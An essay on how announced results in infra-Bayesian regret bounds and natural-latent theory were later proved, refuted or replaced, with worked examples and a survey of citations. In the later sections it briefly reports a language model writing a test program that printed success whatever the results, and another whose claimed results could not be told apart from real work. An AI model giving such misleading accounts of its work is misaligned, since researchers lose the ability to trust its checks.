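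A more common benchmark for unpredictable environments is the best fixed choice in hindsight, but it can be far too demanding here. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of problems with several steps per round in which regret against that benchmark must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### The footnote

The job advertisement went up on 23 March 2022, according to LessWrong's index. Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, looked for someone to re-explain infra-Bayesianism because several people had "bounced off" the existing posts. The theory appealed to Demski partly because it could limit the loss from bad decisions, whereas logical induction seemed able to limit only prediction errors.

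In the discussion underneath, one commenter thought that such guarantees had required a good rule for updating sets of distributions. Kosoy wasn't sure about this and thought good learning algorithms mattered more in practice, though Kosoy had only begun to work on them. The footnote to that remark has the announcement: "I arrived at regret bounds for stochastic linear affine bandits". The bounds were about √*n* in general and about log *n* when there is a gap, "given an appropriate definition" of the word. The algorithm was of the UCB type. (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound" and means choosing the arm with the highest optimistic estimate.)

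Kosoy stated the bounds without hedging. The same comment is more cautious about infra-Bayesian logic, where affine sets "might admit efficient algorithms", so a careful reader could tell that only the bounds were presented as a result. But the claim's status was "announced", because nobody could have checked it from the footnote, which doesn't define the gap, give the constants, list the conditions on the sets or specify the benchmark for regret.

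### The proofs of May 2024

Kosoy's thesis for the Hebrew University of Jerusalem is dated 10 May 2024. Its appendices, which contain the main proofs, run to more than a hundred pages. The proofs came at most about 25 and a half months after the comment, counting from the day of the job advertisement, the earliest the comment could have been posted.

| | Comment | Thesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting | "Stochastic linear affine bandits" | "Linear imprecise bandits", with four stated assumptions |
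| General rate | About √*n* | About √*n*, with the other factors given |
| Rate with a gap | About log *n* | About (log *n*)/*g*, with the other factors given |
| Meaning of "gap" | Not given | A minimum distance between sets of average outcomes |
| Benchmark for regret | Not given | The best worst-case reward |
| Algorithm | UCB type | "Imprecise UCB", given in full |

The rates and the type of algorithm are the same as in the comment. The name changed twice, the second time to "robust linear bandits", so someone searching for the original phrase could easily miss the proofs.

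The algorithm works in cycles:

1. Keep a list of all the hypotheses that still fit the observations.
2. Find the hypothesis on the list with the highest achievable worst-case reward, and choose the arm that is best according to it.
3. Repeat that arm until the average outcome is precise enough to rule out a substantial part of the list.
4. Remove the hypotheses that don't fit, and start again.

In each cycle, the agent either earns about as much as it hoped or learns that the hypothesis was too optimistic. It can't be wrong in this way very often before the list becomes small. The general bound is roughly

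(*R*/*S*) · *Z*² · *W*^(5/6) · √*n* + *Z*² · *C*,

leaving out logarithmic factors. *Z* is the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, *W* is the number of equations that define each arm's set, and *C* is the range of possible rewards. *R* measures how unevenly the hypotheses are scaled. *S* is close to zero if one of the sets nearly grazes the boundary of the possible outcomes, and it can be as large as 1.

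Two of the four assumptions appear in the comment's wording. "Linear" refers to how the sets depend on the unknown hypothesis. "Affine" means that the sets are defined by equations, not by inequalities such as "at least 300 beach trips". In the traffic example, the equation is that beach trips and cinema trips add up to a fixed average. The other two assumptions are that the sets restrict only the average outcome and that the reward is a suitably well-behaved function of the outcome.

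The result is false without the word "affine", which readers would be most likely to drop when repeating the announcement. Kosoy proved that for a simple family of sets defined by inequalities, the regret of any algorithm can grow as fast as *n*^((*D*−3)/(*D*−1)), where *D* is the number of dimensions of the arms. With 21 dimensions, that is *n*^0.9, or about 250,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √*n*.

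### What "an appropriate definition" meant

An agent may not see an arm's worst case while testing it, which is a problem for defining the gap as the difference between the worst cases of the best arm and the next best. For the two settings in the traffic table, that difference would be 72 minutes, but if everyone goes to the beach during the test, the unequal lights look better than the equal ones.

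Kosoy's definition instead concerns false hypotheses that could mislead the agent. Under such a hypothesis, the best worst-case reward is at least as high as it really is, and the arm that appears best isn't really the best. The gap is *g* if, for every such hypothesis, the average outcomes it allows for that arm are at least *g* away from those that are really possible. Trying the arm will then show that the hypothesis is false, whatever the environment does.

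There is a gap whenever every inferior arm at its best is worse than the best arm at its worst. The traffic lights don't meet this condition because the unequal setting sometimes takes only 172 minutes. A reader who relied on the obvious definition would have been using a theorem that Kosoy hadn't announced and didn't prove in the thesis.

The missing constants also mattered. Kosoy applies the log *n* bound to repeated two-player zero-sum games. The factor multiplying log *n* grows as the number of strategy pairs to the power 17/3, which is already about 255,000 with three strategies per player. A standard algorithm guarantees regret of about √(3*n*) in the same game. With a gap of 0.1, and ignoring the remaining constants, the new guarantee is better only after roughly three quadrillion rounds. Someone who had read only "log *n*" would have expected an advantage much sooner, though the algorithm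 may do much better than its guarantee.

The thesis also defers some proofs. Kosoy remarks that hypotheses which only limit the expected reward often lead to poor regret bounds, and says the argument won't be spelled out. A second footnote gives a technical fact about replacing an awkward reward function with a convex one and credits Felix Harder with suggesting the proof, which is omitted. The main theorems don't depend on either claim. The first resembles the result about inequalities, which has a full proof. The later papers haven't needed the second, because their expected rewards are already linear.

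### A general theorem in 2025

The 2024 proofs cover one family of problems. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy published a method for obtaining regret bounds on a much wider class of problems, and the same paper contains the theorems and their proofs.

They started from the decision-estimation coefficient, which *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) had introduced for ordinary probabilities. An agent has a current estimate of how the world responds to its choices. The coefficient measures how much regret the agent might have to accept if the true model is hard to distinguish from that estimate. If the coefficient is small, the agent can always choose so that it either does well or learns something.

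Appel and Kosoy changed what counts as hard to distinguish. A model with sets of distributions can imitate an estimate if its sets contain, or nearly contain, the estimated distributions. They also softened the cutoff, so that a model whose squared distance from the estimate is twice the limit still counts half. Their main theorem is that, over *T* rounds,

regret ≤ 2*T* · dec(*ε*) + *α* + 2*Tδ*, with *ε* = √(*β*/*T*).

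Here dec(*ε*) is the coefficient for models within about *ε* of the estimates, *β* bounds the total error of the estimates over all rounds, and *δ* is the probability that a bound fails. If dec(*ε*) is proportional to *ε*, the first term is proportional to √(*βT*), the familiar square-root rate.

The term *α* limits how much the estimates exaggerate the reward. In ordinary bandit problems, accurate estimates can't exaggerate by much, but they can when the model allows a set of possibilities. Suppose the true model says only that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7. The arm actually gives 0.8, and the agent keeps estimating 0.9. The estimate is consistent with the model, so it counts as having no error, even though the reward falls 0.1 short of it in every round.

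Appel and Kosoy used an imaginary prediction market to limit two kinds of error. Each model has a bettor who profits when the market's estimates fall outside that model's sets, and another bettor, the pessimist, profits when the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can ever hold more than that total, so both kinds of error must stay limited. For 1,000 models and a failure probability of 1%, *β* is at most ln(200,000), or about 12, regardless of the number of rounds.

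The 2025 paper uses a market, partly inspired by logical induction, as part of a regret bound. Demski's job advertisement had contrasted the two theories because logical induction, unlike the other, seemingly couldn't provide such bounds.

The theorem also helps determine which problems an agent can learn, meaning that its regret grows more slowly than some fixed power of *T* below 1. This is possible if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of *ε* and good enough estimates are available. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of *ε*, no algorithm can achieve this. The regret bounds are loose. When the coefficient shrinks like √*ε*, for example, the upper bound grows as *T*^(3/4) and the lower bound only as *T*^(1/2).

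For the bandits in Kosoy's footnote, Appel and Kosoy reduced the factor *Z*² to *Z*, which makes the guarantee ten times as strong when there are ten dimensions. Their result also proves the general √*n* rate a second time, with a different algorithm. Kosoy is an author of both proofs, so the second is weaker confirmation than an outsider's proof would be. The log *n* bound still seems to depend on the 2024 proof alone.

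Their other application is to problems in which actions also move the agent between states. Kosoy's footnote had cited a 2020 paper by Tian and colleagues for a regret bound of this kind. That bound grows as *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of episodes, while the new one grows as √*T* but depends more heavily on the number of states. If we adjust for a difference in how the two papers scale rewards, and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when *T* exceeds *S*⁷*A*, where *S* is the number of states and *A* the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, this means more than 40 million episodes.

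### Computing time

A regret bound limits how many rounds an agent needs to learn, but the agent might need an impractical amount of computing in each round. Kosoy listed computational efficiency as an open problem in 2024. Appel and Kosoy didn't address it either, and noted that their algorithm for problems with states isn't efficient.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) partly filled the gap. It again considers affine sets, but requires the arms and the possible outcomes to form balls (a disc in two dimensions, an ordinary ball in three) and the reward to be linear. For this case it gives an algorithm whose computing time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds. The algorithm's regret is still about √*T*, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors.

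A simpler version of the algorithm shows the main idea. The agent represents what it knows about the possible average outcomes as an ellipsoid (a stretched ball). It plays one arm for a block of *m* rounds and averages the results. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the agent enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log *m* enlargements. Regret is about *m* + *T*/√*m*. Setting *m* to *T*^(2/3) balances the two terms, so regret grows as *T*^(2/3). For a million rounds, the blocks are 10,000 rounds long and each term is 10,000. Kosoy and Pathak's full algorithm improves the growth rate to √*T*.

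They also proved that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. For bandits, then, an efficient algorithm exists in one special case but probably not in some closely related ones. This doesn't directly test Kosoy's hope that affine sets "might admit efficient algorithms", which was about logic. Because the 2026 result is about bandits, it also doesn't settle Appel and Kosoy's question of whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √*T* regret in problems with states.

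## The resampling theorem of 2025: a full proof, a counterexample and a replacement

In August 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell posted a theorem about resampling together with its proof. Unlike Kosoy's footnote of 2022, the post had a precise statement and an argument for every step, so readers could start checking it at once. The theorem was false. Two readers found the faulty step about eight weeks later, and by then Wentworth and Lorell had used the theorem to prove a second one that mattered more to them.

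### Natural latents

A latent variable is one that we use to explain our observations but don't observe directly. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin without showing it to us, tosses it five times, and later tosses it five more times. The observables are the two batches of results, *X*₁ and *X*₂. The latent, Λ, is which coin they drew.

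When Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents, they required two things of them:

- Mediation: to someone who knows Λ, neither batch gives any more information about the other.
- Redundancy: to someone who knows one batch, the other gives no more information about Λ.

The coin meets the first condition exactly, but the second only approximately. Five tosses usually identify the coin. After three heads and two tails, however, there is still a 10% chance that it is the mostly-tails one, so a second batch would help.

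Wentworth and Lorell measure such errors with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) · log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

where *P* is the true distribution and *Q* is the one that would meet the condition exactly. With logarithms to base 2, this is the average number of extra bits someone needs to record the outcomes if they designed their code for *Q*. Using a code for the 90% coin on a fair one wastes 0.74 bits per toss, while the opposite mistake wastes 0.53. The two numbers differ, so KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. It also has no upper limit, because *Q* may give almost no probability to something that really happens. For redundancy, it equals the information that one batch still gives about the coin to someone who already knows the other, which is 0.04 bits here.

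Latents of this kind are called stochastic because they can contain noise. If the same person also tosses an unrelated coin and we add the result to Λ, the errors stay the same, since neither batch gives any information about that toss. In July 2024, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* described a stricter kind, where someone who knows either batch must be almost certain of Λ. The original coin qualifies because one batch leaves only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about it. Adding the unrelated toss to Λ would raise the uncertainty to more than one bit.

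### Nine times the error

Resampling replaces the latent with a random guess. We look only at the second batch, work out how probable each coin is, and draw a new label Λ′ with those probabilities. After three heads and two tails, for example, Λ′ is the mostly-heads coin with probability 90%. Because Λ′ depends only on the second batch, the first batch tells us nothing more about Λ′ once we know the second, so one half of the redundancy condition now holds exactly.

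The theorem was about the other half. In the statement that Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, set out to prove, both redundancy errors of Λ are at most *ε*, every combination of values has a positive probability, and the remaining redundancy error of Λ′ is then at most 9*ε*. The coins stay well within this limit:

| Error in bits | One toss per batch | Five tosses per batch |
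| --- | --- | --- |
| Mediation, original latent | 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy, original latent | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Redundancy after resampling | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The proof had three steps.

1. Shrink the errors. Keep Λ with probability *p* and otherwise replace it with a constant that carries no information. This multiplies every error in the theorem by exactly *p*. If any example broke the bound, a shrunken copy would break it too, so it is enough to prove the bound for tiny errors.
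2. Switch to a distance. For tiny errors, D(*P* ‖ *Q*) should be close to 2Σ(√*P* − √*Q*)², twice the squared Hellinger distance. This is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of square roots, so school geometry applies to it.
3. Add up three short legs. The first runs from the predictions for Λ based on *X*₂ to those based on both batches, and the second from there to the predictions based on *X*₁. The third runs from the predictions for Λ based on *X*₁ to those for Λ′ based on *X*₁. It is short because averaging over the possible second batches can't increase the squared distance. Each leg is at most √(*ε*/2), so the whole path is at most 3√(*ε*/2). Squaring this and doubling it gives 9*ε*.

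Wentworth and Lorell also ran a computer search for bad cases. The worst case it found had an error about four times the sum of the two original errors, or roughly 8*ε*, and they thought a better proof might bring the nine down to four. They attributed some irregular points on their graph to failures of the search program. Jeremy Gillen, an early commenter, wrote that the first step felt "like magic" and was therefore a little suspicious, but that everything else made sense.

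### An approximation that doesn't improve

Gillen and Alfred Harwood were starting a project on natural latents with the research group Dovetail. Harwood and Gillen (2026) recall in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they had meant to compete for a bounty on a related problem, but Wentworth and Lorell apparently solved it themselves just before the project began. Harwood and Gillen instead worked through the published proof, hoping to improve the bound, and found the flaw after about 20 hours.

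The error is in how the first two steps combine. The formula in step 2 comes from an expansion in powers of *δ*/√*P*, where *δ* = √*P* − √*Q*. The later terms become negligible only if *δ* is small compared with √*P*. But step 1 shrinks *P* and *Q* by the same factor, so *δ* and √*P* shrink together and their ratio doesn't change.

Gillen's comment under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* illustrated this with a variable that has two values, 0 and 1. *P* gives the value 0 a probability of *zp*, *Q* gives it *zq*, and *z* shrinks toward zero. The third-order term of the expansion for that value is

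⅓ · ((√(*zq*) − √(*zp*))/√(*zp*))³ = ⅓ · ((√*q* − √*p*)/√*p*)³,

because *z* cancels. With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.4, the term is ⅓ however small *z* becomes. The effect on the approximation, using natural logarithms, is as follows:

| *z* | D(*P* ‖ *Q*) | Approximation from step 2 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.261 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.00162 | 0.00200 | 1.24 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000161 | 0.0000200 | 1.24 |

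Wentworth and Lorell first replied that the expansion multiplies this term by *P*, which does go to zero, so the flaw might not be fatal. But the divergence goes to zero just as fast, and the approximation stays 24% too high. They soon agreed that the approximation works only when *Q*/*P* is close to 1, which the scaling step can't bring about.

The approximation is far too small when *Q* gives an outcome much less probability than *P* does. If *q* is a millionth of *p*, the divergence is about 6.4 times the approximation for small *z*, and this ratio grows without limit as *q* shrinks. If the approximation were never off by more than some fixed percentage, the theorem would still hold with a larger number in place of nine.

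An example with two smoke alarms shows how this breaks the theorem, and it is simpler than the counterexamples Gillen and Harwood posted. Alarm 2 sounds on a small fraction *m* of days. Alarm 1 sounds on half of those days and no others. Let Λ be whether alarm 1 sounds. Knowing whether alarm 1 sounded determines Λ, so one redundancy error is zero. Knowing only whether alarm 2 sounded leaves one bit of uncertainty about Λ on the days when it did, so the other error is *m* bits.

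Resampling from alarm 2 makes Λ′ a fresh fair coin toss on days when alarm 2 sounds and "no" on all other days. So Λ′ is sometimes "yes" when alarm 1 is silent. Someone who knows only that alarm 1 is silent gives this a probability of about *m*/4, and the KL divergence heavily penalizes low probabilities for outcomes that occur. For small *m*, the error after resampling is about *m* · (¼ log₂(4/*m*) − 0.14) bits.

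| Alarm 2 sounds on one day in | Error after resampling ÷ original error |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 5.3 |
| 1 billion | 7.8 |
| 1 trillion | 10.3 |
| 1 trillion trillion | 20.3 |

The ratio passes nine only when alarm 2 sounds less than about once in 69 million years, but it keeps growing, so no fixed number can replace the nine. (Some combinations in this example are impossible, which the theorem forbids. Giving them extremely small probabilities meets the requirement and barely changes the errors.)

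### Counterexamples that looked like rounding errors

Gillen and Harwood's first counterexample had a ratio above 10. Wentworth and Lorell then varied its settings, trying probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, and found larger and larger violations of the bound. Gillen and Harwood followed with a family of examples in which the ratio goes to infinity.

Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own searches, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, but "thought it was just numerical error". Gillen had thought the same and spent a full day looking for a bug in the code. This was a sensible first guess, because standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. It stores 1 − 10⁻⁹¹ as exactly 1, and a calculation that depends on the difference can produce nonsense. Gillen and Harwood had also gone through the proof and felt sure of every step, so a ratio of 10 looked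 like a software problem rather than an interesting discovery.

They kept looking because they wanted numerical support for a tighter bound before trying to prove one. To rule out rounding errors, they repeated the calculation in sympy, which can calculate to any chosen number of digits. Sympy had a bug that occasionally lost precision without warning, so they later moved to Mathematica.

The original search suggested that the error after resampling would never be much more than the sum of all three original errors. That bound fails even though it includes the mediation error. In one of the new examples, the error after resampling was 3.39 times the sum, or 9.77 times the largest of the three.

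Wentworth and Lorell posted their progress in numbered updates under Gillen's comment. By the fourth, they thought there was a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory". They were by then considering a different measure of error, and their first idea was to compare only the predictions about observables, not the latent. A reader asked whether this made the redundancy conditions trivial. It does, because changing how Λ depends on the observables doesn't change the distribution of the observables, so the error would always be zero.

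A partial repair came in the last update, after an evening of "back and forth" with a language model, which they didn't name. Let *Q* be the result of making Λ depend only on *X*₁, *S* the result of making it depend only on *X*₂, and *R* the result of doing the first and then the second. The new theorem is

D(*P* ‖ *R*) ≤ D(*P* ‖ *Q*) + D(*P* ‖ *S*).

Its proof takes a few lines. Averaging can't increase a KL divergence, so D(*S* ‖ *R*) is at most D(*P* ‖ *Q*). And D(*P* ‖ *R*) equals D(*P* ‖ *S*) + D(*S* ‖ *R*), because Λ depends on *X*₂ alone under both *S* and *R*. Substituting the bound into this equation gives the result.

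This resembles the false theorem, but it averages over the original distribution *P* instead of the resampled one. In the alarm example, Λ is never "yes" under *P* when alarm 1 is silent, so the surprise that made the old bound fail has zero weight. Both sides of the new inequality equal *m*. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for a version that covered every kind of diagram they use, but Lorell found numerical counterexamples to it.

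### A true distance

Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, published a replacement on 31 October. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares each of two distributions with their average:

JS(*U* ‖ *V*) = ½ D(*U* ‖ *M*) + ½ D(*V* ‖ *M*), with *M* = (*U* + *V*)/2.

Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between *U* and *V* and shows us one sample from the chosen distribution. The JS divergence is the information the sample gives us about the choice. It can't exceed one bit, so rare outcomes can't make it arbitrarily large.

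More importantly for the proof, its square root is a true distance. Going directly from one distribution to another is never longer than going through a third. Neither the KL divergence nor its square root has this property, as three coins with different chances of heads show:

| Chance of heads | KL | √KL | √JS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 50% to 10% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| From 10% to 1% | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
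| Both legs added | 0.95 | 1.32 | 0.56 |
| From 50% to 1% directly | 2.33 | 1.53 | 0.53 |

Small KL divergences along each leg therefore don't guarantee a small KL divergence from end to end. The 2025 proof needed that guarantee and used step 2 to get it. With JS divergence, the three-leg argument works without approximation or shrinking.

If we resample from *X*₁, one redundancy error becomes zero, and the other is at most (2√*ε*₁ + √*ε*₂)², where *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ are the original redundancy errors. When both equal *ε*, the bound is 9*ε*, the same factor of nine as before. Lorell also bounded the mediation error, which the August theorem hadn't covered, by (2√*ε*₁ + √*ε*ₘ)², where *ε*ₘ is its original value. Both bounds are at most five times the sum of the three original errors, which is looser but easier to remember. For the two alarms, resampling changes the redundancy error from about 0.31*m*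 to 0.28*m* bits, however rarely alarm 2 sounds.

Lorell tested the bounds on systems of three binary variables, first with random distributions and then with a search that adjusted the probabilities to look for violations. The bounds held in both tests. A reader who remembered the earlier counterexamples had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another search, which also found no violations, but the reader hadn't read the code. The model's first program checked four distributions and then printed that all the examples verified the theorem, but it would have printed this whatever the results were.

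Such tests are good at catching algebra mistakes, but they would probably have missed the failure of the August theorem, because in the alarm example the bound holds until *m* falls below about one in 25 billion. The replacement's proof, which is short and uses standard inequalities, is better evidence for it than the tests are.

Lorell wasn't sure whether the whole theory should switch to JS divergence. One commenter defended KL divergence because it measures how much worse predictions are when made with the wrong model, and natural latents are supposed to be what efficient minds arrive at. A theorem about JS errors also doesn't prove the same result, with the same constants, for KL errors, so it couldn't simply be used in the rest of the theory.

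### The second theorem

Wentworth and Lorell had needed resampling for a result they posted on 22 August 2025, one day after the false theorem. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* states that if some stochastic natural latent has small errors, there should also be a deterministic one whose errors are not much larger ("∃" means "there exists"). In April they had offered $500 for a proof, and they spent most of the next four months working on the problem themselves.

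A commenter gave an everyday example. Room temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples, and given the temperature, neither sign gives much information about the other. If both signs also change at about the same temperature, either one gives nearly as much information about the temperature as both together. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, but not a deterministic one, because a foggy mirror doesn't reveal the exact temperature. Whether the room is warm enough to fog the mirror is a deterministic natural latent, because either sign nearly determines it.

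The proof turned the first kind of latent into the second in three moves:

1. Resample the latent from *X*₂, so that it meets one redundancy condition exactly and, according to the resampling theorem, the other conditions approximately.
2. Improve it until nobody can reduce one of its errors without increasing another.
3. Merge any two values that are compatible with the same value of *X*₂. After the first two moves, such values always give the same predictions for *X*₁, so merging them costs nothing, and the result is a function of *X*₂.

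The third move works only for latents that meet one redundancy condition exactly. Wentworth explained in the comments that when he and Lorell improved latents without resampling first, the required structure often wasn't there. So when the resampling theorem failed, nothing guaranteed that the second move's starting point had small errors. The second theorem therefore went from "fully proved" back to "announced". Wentworth and Lorell had expected that theorem to be the basis for nearly all their later work on natural latents.

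Gillen and Harwood then tried to prove it another way. In a follow-up post, Harwood pointed out that two deterministic latents are always available. One is a constant, whose only error is a mediation error equal to the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share. The other is a copy of *X*₁, whose only error is a redundancy error equal to the uncertainty about *X*₁ that remains once *X*₂ is known. In the coin example with one toss per batch, the constant has an error of 0.32 bits and the copy has an error of 0.68 bits.

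The theorem would follow if no stochastic latent could do much better than the best of these simple choices, but a commenter on *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* gave a counterexample. It uses two strings of 2*k* random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, but the constant and the copies all have errors of *k* bits, so a general proof would have to consider other latents too.

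Searches still suggested that the theorem was true. When both observables had two possible values, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. With three values each, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79, though the search often got stuck on latents that weren't the best. Harwood and Gillen nearly proved the theorem for two equally likely values. They showed that small changes couldn't improve their candidate for the best stochastic latent, but they didn't rule out that a very different latent was better. In January 2026 they had no good lead for the general case and guessed that an automated theorem prover might solve it in a year or two.

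### The paper of September 2025

Between the announcement and the refutation, Wentworth and Lorell finished a paper on when one agent's concepts are functions of another's. When they posted it to the forum, they described the version they had written in March 2025 as mediocre. That version used stochastic latents, so all of its results needed an awkward caveat. The second theorem seemed to allow them to use deterministic latents throughout "without sacrificing generality".

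None of the new paper's theorems depends on that claim. Under the main theorem, if one latent mediates between the observables and each observable determines a second latent, then the first latent determines the second, with an error of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 tosses. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about whether most of the first batch were heads. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. The proof combines a few general rules for working with diagrams of dependence, and resampling is not one of them.

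The refutation therefore left the paper's mathematics intact but narrowed its application. A researcher who had found a stochastic natural latent in some data could no longer assume that there was also a deterministic one to which the paper's theorems would apply.

### A proof that nobody wanted to read

On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof of the second theorem. The delivery lag was 354 days, measured from 22 August 2025 and disregarding the faulty proof. Lorell had spent about a month having language models write a machine-checked proof in the formal language Lean. The new proof doesn't repair the resampling theorem, which remains refuted for KL divergence.

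The statement is slightly stronger than the original goal. There is a constant *C* such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most *C* times that of any stochastic latent. The proof gave *C* = 1,771, so a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees only that some deterministic latent has an error below 1.8 bits, more than the information in a coin toss. Lorell didn't publish the argument in prose and hadn't studied its details closely.

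This reversed the situation of August 2025, when people could read the proof but no computer had checked it. Another researcher had already formalized the conjecture independently and without AI, and a short addition to Lorell's files proved that version too, which was good evidence that Lorell's formal statement was the intended one. This researcher also ran the solution through a stricter checking program to avoid trusting anything an AI had written.

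Language models had been less helpful to someone else who tried the same thing. After about two weeks of prompting, Claude Fable reported a similar result with a large constant. It then spent another week trying to formalize the result, finding and fixing flaws dozens of times without finishing. The person gave up, unable to tell how much of the work was real.

Once a verified proof existed, others improved it quickly, again with much help from language models. They reduced the constant to 698, then 517, then 96, and then to less than 7, in a Lean proof with a guide for human readers. The searches had suggested that the constant's true value was about 1.8, but a computer-assisted proof outside Lean has since shown that it is more than 2. That proof uses an example with 30 points on a circle, which the searches over two or three values per observable couldn't have found.

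Claude Opus 5 also found a counterexample to a variant proposed by one researcher, who wanted to keep the deterministic latent's mediation error no larger than the stochastic latent's and compare only their redundancy errors. In the counterexample, *X*₁ is a fair coin toss, *X*₂ is a record of it that is sometimes wrong, and the stochastic latent reveals *X*₁ with a small probability *λ* and otherwise stays blank. Its redundancy error is proportional to *λ*, but any deterministic latent with as little mediation error has a redundancy error that doesn't shrink with *λ*. The ratio of the deterministic latent's redundancy error to the stochastic latent's is at least 1/*λ*, which grows without bound as *λ* shrinks. The researcher accepted that the variant was false and started on a weaker one.

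The same researcher, working mainly with GPT-5.6, produced a Lean proof for any number of observables, read through the formal definitions and was satisfied with them. The theorem turned out to cover only a weaker kind of natural latent, recoverable from all the observables but one, whereas the researcher had meant the kind recoverable from any single observable. Lean had accepted the proof because it was correct for the weaker kind, and the researcher later extended it to cover both.

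## Whether later posts and papers said that a result was unproved

Most people who use a theorem learn about it from a later post, interview or survey, and few go back to read the proof. They depend on the later writer to tell them how much of the proof exists. That writer can mislead them by citing an unproved result as proved, overstating what a proved theorem establishes, or failing to pass on a correction.

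### Fourteen citations

The table below covers the Telephone Theorem before its full proof of March 2023, the maximum-entropy claim after December 2022, and the two theorems about natural latents from August 2025. It is a convenience sample. Most of the texts came from following links to and from the announcements and corrections, which favors texts by people close to the work.

*The Telephone Theorem* ends with a list of 36 posts and comments that link to it, 30 of them from before 16 March 2023. The table includes only three of those 30: Wentworth's project update *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, and *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts*, a reader's notes on Wentworth's work. It also includes two readers' comments under the theorem's own post. All three linking texts treat the theorem as established, but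 the other 27 might all be more careful, so percentages from this table don't describe the field.

The latest text on the maximum-entropy claim is *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against the natural abstraction hypothesis and dates from December 2024 or earlier.

| Result | Citing text | Date | Wording | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone Theorem | *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* | 20 September 2021 | "My most exciting result of the last six months" | Stated as proved |
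| Telephone Theorem | AXRP | 23 May 2022 | "this core result called the telephone theorem" | Stated as proved |
| Telephone Theorem | A reader's review | Undated | "This is a great theorem" | Stated as proved |
| Telephone Theorem | Another reader's comment | Undated | "no proof or precise formulation is yet in the text" | Called a sketch |
| Telephone Theorem | *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* | 1 February 2023 | "information not conserved perfectly by each interaction is eventually destroyed" | Stated as proved |
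| Maximum entropy | *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* | 1 February 2023 | "two arguments, plus empirical evidence" | Attributed to Wentworth |
| Maximum entropy | *Natural Abstractions* | 16 March 2023 | "it seems that proof didn't work after all" | Marked as corrected |
| Maximum entropy | *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* | 16 March 2023 | "it is unclear how relevant gKPD is to natural abstractions" | Corrected in part |
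| Maximum entropy | *Abstractions are not Natural* | By 29 December 2024 | "such as work on Koopman-Pitman-Darmois" | No status given |
| August 2025 theorems | *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* | 22 August 2025 | "At long last, we have a proof" | Stated as proved |
| August 2025 theorems | Wentworth and Lorell, forum post | 4 September 2025 | "without sacrificing generality" | Stated as proved |
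| August 2025 theorems | *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* | 31 October 2025 | "showed us that we were wrong" | Marked as corrected |
| August 2025 theorems | Harwood, short post | Undated, after the flaw came to light | "We are still trying to prove" | Marked as open |
| August 2025 theorems | *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* | January 2026 | "Small Steps Towards Proving" (title) | Marked as open |

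In six of the fourteen, the writer or speaker treats the result as proved. Four of those six are by the people who had announced it.

### Unproved results cited as proved

Before March 2023, the Telephone Theorem had a proof only for the case in which successive messages lose no further information. Wentworth didn't mention this gap in the project update of September 2021, but did say there that the maximum-entropy form had "rough mathematical arguments" under extra assumptions "but no general proof yet". A reader who noticed the difference would naturally conclude that the Telephone Theorem did have a general proof.

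The interview is more informative about the theorem's limits. Daniel Filan, the host, asked whether the natural abstraction hypothesis was "a natural abstraction theorem yet". Wentworth replied that there were "some pretty decent theorems" for worlds like ours, where things interact directly only with their neighbors. He added that most information "presumably" fails to survive over long distances, and that the mathematics did not yet cover which agents would share abstractions. He did not say that one of the proofs was incomplete.

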